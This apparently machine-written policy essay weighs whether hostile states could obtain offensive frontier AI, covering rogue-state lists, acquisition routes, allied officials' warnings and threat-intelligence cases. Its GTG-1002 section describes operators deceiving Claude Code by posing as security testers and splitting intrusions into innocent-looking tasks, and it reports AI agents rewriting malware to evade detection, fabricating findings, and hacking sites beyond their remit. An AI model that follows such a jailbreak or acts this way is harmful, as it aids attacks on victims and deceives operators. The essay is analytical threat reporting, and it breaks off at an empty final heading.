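# Rogue states and offensive frontier AI: the evidence for governments' fears and the case for a collective response

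## The states in question and the ways they could obtain a powerful model

US officials have used the label "rogue state" since the 1990s for governments that, in their view, defy international rules and seek dangerous weapons. For most of that time, those weapons were nuclear, chemical and biological. Allied governments now also worry about artificial intelligence. They warn that hostile or isolated states may soon have AI systems that can carry out serious cyberattacks or help make weapons, and they argue that no country can deal with this alone. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which states they mean and how a government without such a system could obtain one.

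### Where the label came from

President Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in July 1985, before the phrase "rogue states" came into use. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) describes how senior Pentagon officials began in 1990 to speak of well-armed, hostile Third World powers as a threat the United States had to prepare for. That April, the Army's chief of staff, General Carl Vuono, wrote of the growing arsenals of tanks, ballistic missiles and chemical weapons in such countries. President Clinton's national security adviser then turned the theme into a policy in *Confronting Backlash States* (Lake, 1994), which urged the United States to contain five regimes (Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya) and eventually to transform them.

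There was no written test for which states counted as rogues, but *Post–cold War Policy*, in the reference work American Foreign Relations, reconstructs four informal criteria: a rogue pursued weapons of mass destruction, supported terrorism, severely abused its own citizens and loudly criticised the United States. Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya met all four at least some of the time. On this account, Cuba was included solely because of the political influence of Cuban Americans. Washington left out Syria because it hoped for Syrian help in Arab-Israeli talks, and Pakistan because of ties left over from the Cold War.

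When the State Department retired the phrase "rogue state" in June 2000, observers disagreed on how many countries it covered. Bowen's *Rogue States* (2000) counted four, O'Sullivan's *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric* (2000) counted five, and the Mail & Guardian's *USA Drops "Rogue State" Classification* (2000) named seven, including Syria.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced on a radio programme that the department now spoke of "states of concern" instead of "rogue states", and reporters spent much of that day's briefing trying to find out what had changed. In the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000), the spokesman, Richard Boucher, confirmed that the new phrase covered the same countries and that policy towards them was the same. He declined to say how many there were, and when asked whether Pakistan was one, he said he was not trying to create categories.

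The term "rogue states" came back within about two years. The White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, in the chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, listed five attributes of such states. They largely repeat the informal criteria of the 1990s, with contempt for international law and threats to neighbours added. Two of the strategy's claims matter for the argument about AI. It said that rogue states were determined to acquire "other advanced military technology" as well as weapons of mass destruction, wording broad enough to cover later technologies. It also said that their leaders took more risks than Soviet leaders had, so the threat of retaliation was less likely to restrain them. The strategy used this second claim to argue for striking first, so the label was already part of an argument about how to treat these states.

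The "rogue state" label has a poor record as a basis for a collective response. O'Sullivan thought it helped rally support at home but did harm abroad, because European governments took it as a sign that Washington preferred punishment. Litwak, in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy*, found the policy politically selective and also noted that the main US allies had rejected it. O'Sullivan proposed applying the word to particular kinds of behaviour instead of to regimes, so that a country could shed it by changing what it did.

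### The lists in use today

US agencies now use lists with other names, each drawn up for its own purpose. The State Sponsors of Terrorism list has shrunk to three countries. Jackson and Pitas (2026), in *US removes Syria's designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism list*, reported Syria's removal on 24 August 2026, and NOTUS's *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List* names the three that remain. The Commerce Department's list of "foreign adversaries" is in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and the Justice Department's list is in eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) names four countries for the Pentagon's ban on certain foreign AI systems, and Cuba is not one of them.

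| List | What it governs | Countries named |
|---|---|---|
| State Sponsors of Terrorism (State Department) | Foreign aid, defence exports, some financial dealings | Cuba, Iran, North Korea |
| Covered nations (Pentagon) | AI systems the department may not use or buy | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia |
| Foreign adversaries (Commerce Department) | Technology transactions | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, the Maduro regime in Venezuela |
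| Countries of concern (Justice Department) | Access to government-related and bulk personal data | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela |
| Proposed investment rule (Treasury, October 2026) | American investment in sensitive technologies | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela under Maduro |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (bill, October 2026) | Which companies a standards agency consults | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia |

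Which states are listed depends on diplomacy as well as conduct. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) notes that the Treasury's proposal covers a Venezuelan regime that, by the Treasury's account, no longer exists. Washington recognised Delcy Rodríguez as head of state in March 2026, and the proposal leaves her government out. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the proposal included Russia days after President Trump waived sanctions on the country.

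The list of countries in the last row's bill could easily be mistaken for an assessment of their AI capabilities. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, to work with industry on voluntary standards for protecting AI models from foreign exploitation and for using AI in cyber defence. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* reported that the bill identifies North Korea, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba as countries of concern. According to the fuller description in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the list is part of the definition of the companies NIST is to work with, which excludes any business with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters,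 in one of the five. This is a sensible way to decide who helps write American security standards, but it doesn't assess what those countries can do with AI. Given how Cuba came to be on such lists, its inclusion is weak evidence of technical capability.

### Three situations under one heading

Under a single word like "adversaries", officials run together governments whose positions have little in common.

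North Korea, Iran and Cuba are isolated states with little compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips and time. The relevant question for them is whether they can obtain a model that someone else has built. Russia is a great power with formidable intelligence services, but no Russian company is among the leading developers of AI models, so in this respect Russia is closer to the isolated states than to China.

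China has its own frontier AI industry and can build a powerful model without anyone's permission, though it is uncertain how far its models trail the best American ones. It could also supply models to other states. At a House hearing in June 2026, the chairman, Representative Andy Ogles, said that Congress had opened an investigation into the spread of Chinese AI models (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). A policy meant to keep a powerful model from North Korea therefore has to account for the models Chinese companies release, as well as restricting access to American ones.

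Other states merely decline to join Western arrangements. They may want to buy chips from whoever sells them, or distrust a control regime they had no part in designing. Refusing to take a side is not evidence that a state intends to attack, though some definitions of a rogue state include these countries. Hoover Digest, for example, once counted "militant policies of nonalignment" among the marks of a rogue state, alongside terrorism and the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. A nonaligned country can still matter to a system of controls, because goods and services may pass through it to somebody else. But that is a problem with trade routes, and treating the country as an enemy is likely to make it worse.

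### Models, weights and offensive capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make one by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good. After training, these numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Training takes far more compute than running a single copy, and copying the file takes almost none. A state that could never afford to train a leading model might therefore still obtain one.

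The frontier moves as models improve, so a model can fall well behind it while remaining as capable as it was on the day of its release. Researchers use the term "capability lag" for the time between a leading model reaching a given level and another group's model reaching it. A state that is a year behind has the abilities that leading models had a year ago, and how dangerous those are depends partly on whether defenders have since fixed the flaws that those models could find.

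A model's offensive capability is what it adds to its user's power to attack, chiefly in cyber operations and in making biological or chemical weapons. This depends partly on the user, because a model that would give a novice a new ability may just make an experienced hacking unit faster. A model that only repeats what is in a textbook adds little for either.

The US government has begun to define an official capability threshold, but only for cyber operations. An executive order of 2 June 2026, which National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises, tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to devise classified tests of cyber ability. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before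 release. Because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot tell where the threshold is. Ogles's opening statement at the June hearing gave a rough idea of the abilities that worry officials, though it was a politician's description rather than a measurement. He said that finding a serious unknown flaw in widely used software had until recently taken skilled researchers months, and that the newest models could find and exploit such flaws on their own. He added that the developer of the most advanced model had judged it too dangerous for public release and had instead shared it with roughly 50 large companies.

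### Five routes

The cheapest way for these states to gain access to a powerful model is to use a foreign company's service under cover. Their operators don't need advanced chips, but they do need an account under a false name or through a front company, and payments and an internet connection that hide their location. The company can stop them by checking its customers, watching for suspicious use and keeping its most dangerous models off general sale. It can also close the account as soon as it learns who is behind it.

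A state has more independence if it downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. It then needs only enough chips to run the model. No one can recall the weights once they have spread, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The only reliable way to prevent this is for the developer not to publish the weights, and American and European law cannot force a Chinese developer to withhold them.

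Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's ability. It requires a large number of answers from the stronger model, usually collected through accounts with its developer, as well as a weaker model to improve and the compute to train it. Developers can hinder distillation by detecting and closing accounts that harvest answers in bulk, and the AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST define these "distillation attacks" and develop standards for preventing them. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI systems, according to a CNBC report cited in ThreatBeat's *Rewriting the Rules of Cyber Defense*.

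A state that steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. It needs a way into the developer's network or a cooperative insider, a means of moving a very large file out unnoticed, and chips to run the model afterwards. Good security at the developer is the main obstacle. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* describes a proposal by Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly that would have the NSA write guidance on protecting weights and countering insiders.

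A state that trains its own model needs large numbers of advanced chips, electricity, data, money and engineers who know how to use them. Governments have more ways to obstruct this route than any other, through supply controls, which deny a buyer goods, services or knowledge. Export licences for AI chips are the familiar example. The Treasury's proposal would similarly restrict capital by prohibiting most American investment in AI in the listed countries, where the present programme often requires only notification.

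These barriers cannot replace one another. Licence rules for chips don't stop a state from using a covert account on the provider's own machines, and even the strictest customer checks don't stop it from downloading a model file that is already on the internet. Nonproliferation, meaning policy to stop a dangerous capability spreading to further states or groups, therefore requires different measures for each route. If governments tried to close the routes by agreement, they would also need verification, a way to check that the other parties comply. This would be harder for copied files than for data centres, because files are much easier to hide.

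### Use, acquisition and development

Much of the public argument about rogue states and AI conflates three claims that need separate evidence. The first, use, is that people working for such a state employ AI in their operations, whatever its quality and however they got it. A company that catches a North Korean team writing fraudulent emails with its chatbot has shown only this. The second, acquisition, is the stronger claim that the state could get a frontier model, or something close to one, under its own control, where no supplier can switch it off. The relevant evidence is the quality of published weights, the security of developers and the number of chips the state has to run the model. The third, development, is that the state could train a frontier model itself, for which the relevant evidence is its supply of chips, power and skilled people.

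Covert access to a leading company's service counts as use, although the operators may have most of what an owner would have while the account stays open. Proof of one claim does not establish the others. A government can use chatbots every day without being close to training a model, and a government that cannot train one might still steal one. Evidence about one country also does not settle what another can do. China's success in developing models does not show that Iran could build one, but it directly affects what Iran could download.

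## What governments and intelligence agencies have said

Since the spring of 2026, ministers and agency heads in several allied countries have warned the public about AI in hostile hands. Most of their statements about hostile states concern the use of AI, and a few concern its acquisition. Nobody quoted below says that North Korea or Iran could train a frontier model. Officials differ widely in how sure they say they are and how much evidence they show, and press reports have sometimes overstated their warnings.

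### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026, six heads of cyber security bodies in those countries signed a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The three-page document is written for company boards and senior managers.

The signatories predict that frontier models will "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and say that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They don't say exactly what will have happened by then, how likely it is, or how anyone could later judge whether the transformation had come. They also use the contrast between months and years for a more modest claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months instead of years. The Australian Signals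 Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence agency, used this version in its summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). The modest claim is easy to accept because it requires only that models keep improving at roughly their recent pace, but the agencies give no argument for the bolder prediction, which needs one.

The agencies advise organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security fixes faster, retire unsupported software, tighten access to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They admit that none of this is new, but say AI has made it urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. For example, a company that takes six weeks to install a fix was tolerably safe when attackers needed two months to build a working exploit, but is exposed if they need two days. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security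 (2026) repeated the call to organisations in Canada two days after the joint statement.

Only one sentence directly concerns hostile states: "Adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively." The signatories name no adversary, describe no case and give no figure, and "adversaries" could mean criminal gangs as easily as governments. They claim that adversaries use AI, but do not say whether any state could acquire or build a frontier model.

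Some press reports added claims that the statement doesn't make. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that the alliance expected hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 and Daybreak, made by the leading American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, to become broadly available to the public within the year. The statement signed by the six officials doesn't mention either company or its products, and it doesn't forecast public availability, though that forecast may well be correct. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) described the agencies as arguing that AI-driven attacks able to overwhelm the defences of government and business were only months away, which is also stronger than the statement's wording. CyberScoop's addition matters more because it predicts who will have these models, whereas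 the statement predicts what they will be able to do.

### Where the names of the adversaries come from

The names of states come from speeches that individual officials gave around the same time. Richard Horne, who signed the statement as head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had spoken in April at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber conference. Daily Maverick (2026) reported him as saying that crime such as ransomware was still the most common risk to organisations. The NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, and he said that most of the most serious ones now came "directly or indirectly" from nation states, including China.

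In June Horne gave figures for state-linked cyber attacks on Britain in a lecture at RUSI, a London defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and believed that around 75% had links to state actors. Horne named Russia, China and Iran. These figures are much better evidence that hostile states attack Britain than anything in the joint statement, because they include a total, a period and a share. But the 75% is still the agency's belief, which RUSI's headline states as fact, and a link to a state may mean anything from an attack by an intelligence officer to one by a gang that a government tolerates. The figures don't show how many attackers used AI, or whether it made any difference to those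 who did.

Dan Jarvis, the UK security minister, discussed both hostile states and frontier AI in his speech at CYBERUK. According to Computer Weekly, he said that Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic had at first restricted, had found critical flaws that human experts and automatic tools had missed for over two decades. He also said that hostile states had learned to "quietly hollow us out" instead of confronting Britain directly. Both remarks may be true, but they amount to a warning about hostile states armed with such a model only if those states have one or can soon get one, and neither remark supports that.

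The most specific official accusation about acquisition came in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, which the NSA (2026) announced on 8 September 2026. The advisory accuses companies based in China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American AI developers. The accusation is relevant to Iran and North Korea only indirectly, because those companies could publish the weights of any models they improve.

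### How agencies grade likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts in Britain and the United States give probability terms fixed meanings, so readers don't have to guess what "likely" means. The British government calls its scale the probability yardstick. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies.

| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
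|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts grade their confidence separately from likelihood. They rate it high, moderate or low according to how good their sources are, how far those sources agree and how much the reasoning relies on assumptions. An analyst can therefore judge an event likely with low confidence when the evidence points that way but there isn't much of it. Under the American rules, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

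The June statement contains neither kind of grade. The most recent graded judgement dates from 2025, when a minister announced in the UK government's *cyber is a poster child for growth* that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. According to the minister's summary, the assessment was that AI would make cyber attacks more frequent and more intense in the coming years. The NCSC published it that May, and it covers the period to 2027.

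The NCSC expressed different levels of confidence in three of its judgements. It held that AI would almost certainly make elements of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to keep up. And it thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The first judgement was a safe one, since useful software nearly always makes some part of a job more efficient. The third was riskier, and events have tested it. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI admitted in 2026 that a combination of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had reached its production database. It is debatable whether that counts as an advanced attack in the NCSC's sense. But if the agency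 was wrong, it underestimated AI, which would count against the view that security agencies always exaggerate.

US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That near-certainty applies to China's aims, not to its chances of success, and the judgement has no bearing on what the isolated states can build.

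### What ministers have said

In an essay published on 6 July 2026 in the magazine of Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank, Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, wrote that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026) describes technological change, geopolitical instability, economic coercion and climate change as parts of one gathering storm, and mentions cyber attacks "from the other side of the world" that shut British firms overnight.

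Her case rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. *UK's top diplomat warns of 'AI Hiroshima' and shifting world order* (Bicer, 2026) quotes her argument that countries reached agreement on nuclear technology only after they had seen Hiroshima and asked what would happen if the bomb fell into the wrong hands. She said the world must not wait for an AI equivalent. This is a reason to act early, but agreement came more slowly after Hiroshima than she made it sound. States did not open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature until 1968, twenty-three years later, and by then five of them had tested a bomb.

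The National reports that Cooper's essay named several AI risks, including autonomous weapons that can kill, chatbots that radicalise their users and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. None of these depends on a hostile state getting hold of a frontier model. She came closer to that fear in a Guardian interview, which HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre cei mai importanți diplomați din Europa avertizează* reports in Romanian. She said that malicious actors would use the technology against Britain, whether through hybrid threats, state-backed criminal groups or terrorists. This is a prediction, with no state named and no example given.

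Cooper's remedy also differs from the usual idea of a collective response to rogue states, because she urged governments including those of the United States and China to agree on international rules. In the same essay, she wrote that Washington was withdrawing from its role as guarantor of global security and that Britain would be stronger if it depended less on any single ally. Citing her in support of an American-led bloc against hostile AI powers would leave out much of what she wrote.

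Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, spoke at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, in his first speech since the post gained a seat in the cabinet. The official transcript, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), contains the clearest ministerial statement of why one country cannot cope alone. He said it is "impossible to be an isolated island" because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly. He added that Britain would make AI a central focus of its G20 presidency in 2027. Open distribution is a strong point about how rogue states could acquire AI, but it applies to everyone with an internet connection, and Narayan did not tie it to any particular state.

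The press picked up a different line from Kanishka Narayan's speech, that a breach of Britain's own cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that his evidence was an incident in Australia in which an OpenAI agent hacked a government website and accessed private data. (The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records.) The main example in a speech on national security was therefore an American company's product out of control, with no hostile government involved. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* says he also cited the NCSC's judgement that AI will almost certainly make elements of intrusion more effective. Listeners could easily have applied the 95% implied by the agency's "almost certainly" to the minister's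 own prediction. On the British probability scale, "likely" means 55–75% and "inevitable" does not appear, so his phrase is a politician's emphasis rather than an estimate.

Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, gave a foreign policy speech to the Senate on 24 November 2026. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* quotes her as saying that AI makes foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise". This is again a claim that AI is being used, and it concerns propaganda and covert influence more than weapons or break-ins. The Straits Times' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge*, working from advance extracts, says that she offered some support by citing recent foreign disinformation operations. She also drew a parallel with nuclear nonproliferation, which Australia had helped to shape, and said that Australia meant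 to do the same with AI.

Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, wrote in a submission to a parliamentary committee, which Information Age also covers, that accessible AI tools were likely to blur the lines between state-sponsored activity, ordinary crime and influence operations. If he is right, investigators will find it harder to show that a state was behind an attack, just as more states have the tools.

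One rough test of how seriously a government takes its own warning is what burdens it will accept in response. Australia plans a dedicated AI safety regulator and mandatory protections in 2027. The Straits Times traces these plans to the health-system breach, the same accident that Narayan cited. Britain has committed itself to less. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that Narayan's announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. But ITPro also reports that two government pilot schemes had already used frontier AI to find and help fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

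### How much an official warning is worth

The best reason to listen to intelligence agencies is that they know things outsiders can't. They intercept messages, run agents and talk to victims who never go public. In the winter of 2021–22, the American and British governments warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Many allied officials and independent analysts doubted the warning, but it was right. An agency may have equally good evidence for what it says about AI but be unable to publish it without losing the source.

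Iraq is the best reason for caution about intelligence assessments. In October 2002 the US agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of assessment, which stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. It added that Iraq could make a nuclear weapon in "months to a year" once it had enough fissile material. After the invasion, American-led inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

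The inquiries explained how this happened, and most of the causes could recur with AI. A single defector, codenamed Curveball, supplied most of the story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts could not question him properly about his claims. CIA analysts thought a shipment of aluminium tubes was for centrifuges, while Energy Department specialists correctly thought the tubes were better suited to rockets. Analysts also based new estimates on old ones without repeating the doubts attached to them. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's public dossier had left out the analysts' warnings about how thin the intelligence was. It also saw a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom, partly because the agencies were trying not to repeat earlier mistakes.

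Allies that share intelligence also share its errors, as Curveball's case shows, so six signatures from five countries don't amount to six independent judgements. The Five Eyes signatories themselves call their partnership "deep and transparent". Their agreement is good evidence that no member had a strong objection, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the shared judgement is true.

The officials also have an interest in warning early, because the public will blame a cyber agency far more for failing to warn of a disaster than for warning of one that never comes. Warnings can also help agencies win budgets and powers. These incentives do not make a warning false, and the June advice would be sound even if frontier models stopped improving tomorrow. But we can infer little from an agency's urgent tone, because it would adopt the same tone across quite a wide range of beliefs.

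Officials' claims about what AI models can do are much easier to check than the 2002 claims about Iraq's supposed weapons. Iraq was a closed country, whereas independent researchers can test many of the models that officials are warning about, including those on general sale. Outsiders still depend on the Five Eyes agencies to learn what rogue states are doing with AI, such as whether North Korean hackers have stolen a set of weights or what an Iranian military laboratory is running on its chips. Official testimony could be most valuable on these questions, but the public statements so far contain almost nothing about them.

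Outside experts' views on the issues raised by the June warning are mixed. The expert in Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) thought that nobody could patch their way out of the problem, a complaint that the standard advice is too weak. Philip Zelikow, the historian who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, was more sceptical in a Hoover Institution interview that predates the 2026 warnings. Asked about the threat from authoritarian actors, he said of the great dangers, "we don't know", and added that early predictions about game-changing technologies usually turn out to be wrong. If he is right, nobody can know enough to give a firm forecast of "months". Even so, he thought that knowledge of frontier AI was spreading very fast, and that the United States shouldn't count on an unassailable lead and should evaluate the threats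 with its most reliable friends and develop countermeasures. The agencies could similarly argue that a company needn't be sure of the forecast to follow their advice, because doing so costs little compared with a major breach.

The June statement named no government, so none had an accusation to answer. When allied officials do name states, those states usually deny the accusation and sometimes make one of their own. North Korea dismissed as absurd the American claim that it was behind the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. After the United States and its allies accused a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon of infiltrating American infrastructure, a Chinese government cyber centre published reports in 2024 saying that US agencies had invented the story. In 2025, China's security ministry accused the NSA of hacking China's national time service. A government would probably deny the charge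 whether or not it was guilty, so a denial is little evidence either way. Denials deserve more weight when the accuser has published nothing that a third party could examine.

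## Recorded uses of AI by hostile states

Officials have published few cases of hostile states using AI, so most public knowledge of it comes from the companies whose products those states have used, chiefly Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies watch their services for abuse, close the accounts they catch and describe some of them in threat reports. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI judged that its models had given the hackers only limited, incremental help. The cases from 2025 and 2026 are more serious than these earlier ones, though how much more depends on what each group could already do without AI.

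### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into organisations in several countries. It named the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes attacks on roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims.

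The operators had built a program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software. The program split each attack into small technical jobs, so that each looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to several copies of the model. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, moved on to other machines, sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and kept notes so that another operator could take over.

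Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided whether to go from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the task.

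The 80–90% figure is the best-known fact about the case, but it is less certain than it looks. Anthropic estimated it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't say what counts as a unit of work. It also saw only what passed through Claude. The group apparently handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and Anthropic couldn't see what they did with it, so the model's share of the whole operation may well have been lower.

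Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use every day, so it didn't need new techniques. Using Claude for much of the labour let a few people attack many organisations at once.

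Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. That would matter a great deal for isolated states short of skilled hackers, but this case isn't evidence for it, because Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professional. Better evidence came ten months later in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covering activity between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access to Claude, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics.

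Several security researchers complained in November 2025, with some justification, that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account of GTG-1002. The company named no victim and no Chinese agency. It also left out the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other defenders search their own records for the same intruder. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the company attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence", but the company gave no reasons for blaming a state. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence. However, it is unlikely to have invented a story in which spies manipulated its own product into working for them. The basic account is probably true, but the attribution and the percentages rest on the company's word.

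### North Korea's remote workers

For years, North Korea has placed its people in remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false names to earn money for the regime and sometimes to steal data. The US government was warning employers about the scheme in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic*, thousands of North Koreans have used fake or stolen identities to get hired at American companies, and have brought in millions of dollars.

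Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, named after the company's label for one of the groups involved, dates the use of AI by North Korean remote IT workers to 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) listed their employment scheme among its main cases of misuse, and Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) adds that the workers had targeted Fortune 500 companies. They used Claude to invent identities and work histories, to prepare for interviews and, once hired, to do parts of the job. The help with the job itself probably matters most, because a worker hired under a false name still has to produce working code. If a model can do that, the regime no longer needs a trained programmer for every post.

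By March 2026 Microsoft (2026) was describing AI as a way for these workers to keep up the fraud at large scale and low cost. CyberScoop reported that three North Korean groups were using AI to stay in jobs for longer. Microsoft had also seen hackers experimenting with agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions, but not at scale. It thought the agents' unreliability was limiting their use. In April Microsoft (2026) noted that some of the fraudulent hires led to data theft or extortion.

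These uses of AI make an existing fraud bigger and cheaper, which helps a government under sanctions, but they are far from a cyber weapon. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a case that comes closer. APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. It does not say whether APT45 has used any of them.

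### Russian espionage against Ukraine

The most detailed Russian case concerns a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The company says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking team that the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

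Its most interesting use of AI was to keep its malware undetected. Security companies normally slow down a spy agency by learning to recognise its malware, which forces the agency to spend time and money on a new version. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. Anthropic says that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them, but it does not show that this happened to Ukraine's defenders.

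A Microsoft report from July 2026, two months before Anthropic's, supports part of this case. It covers the same method GTG-20006 used to reach some victims, through companies that run hotel wifi. AI seems to have made Midnight Blizzard faster, but it was already among the world's best hacking groups. In 2020, years before any model could have helped it much, it got into several US government departments by tampering with a software supplier's updates.

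Other Russian groups have built AI into their malware. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* names APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, as the user of a program that queries a language model during an attack. Ukraine's computer emergency team had already examined the program in July 2025 and found that it sent its queries to Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. Because the model was published, the group could use it against Ukraine without an account with its developer.

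### Iran's naval targeting and surveillance at home

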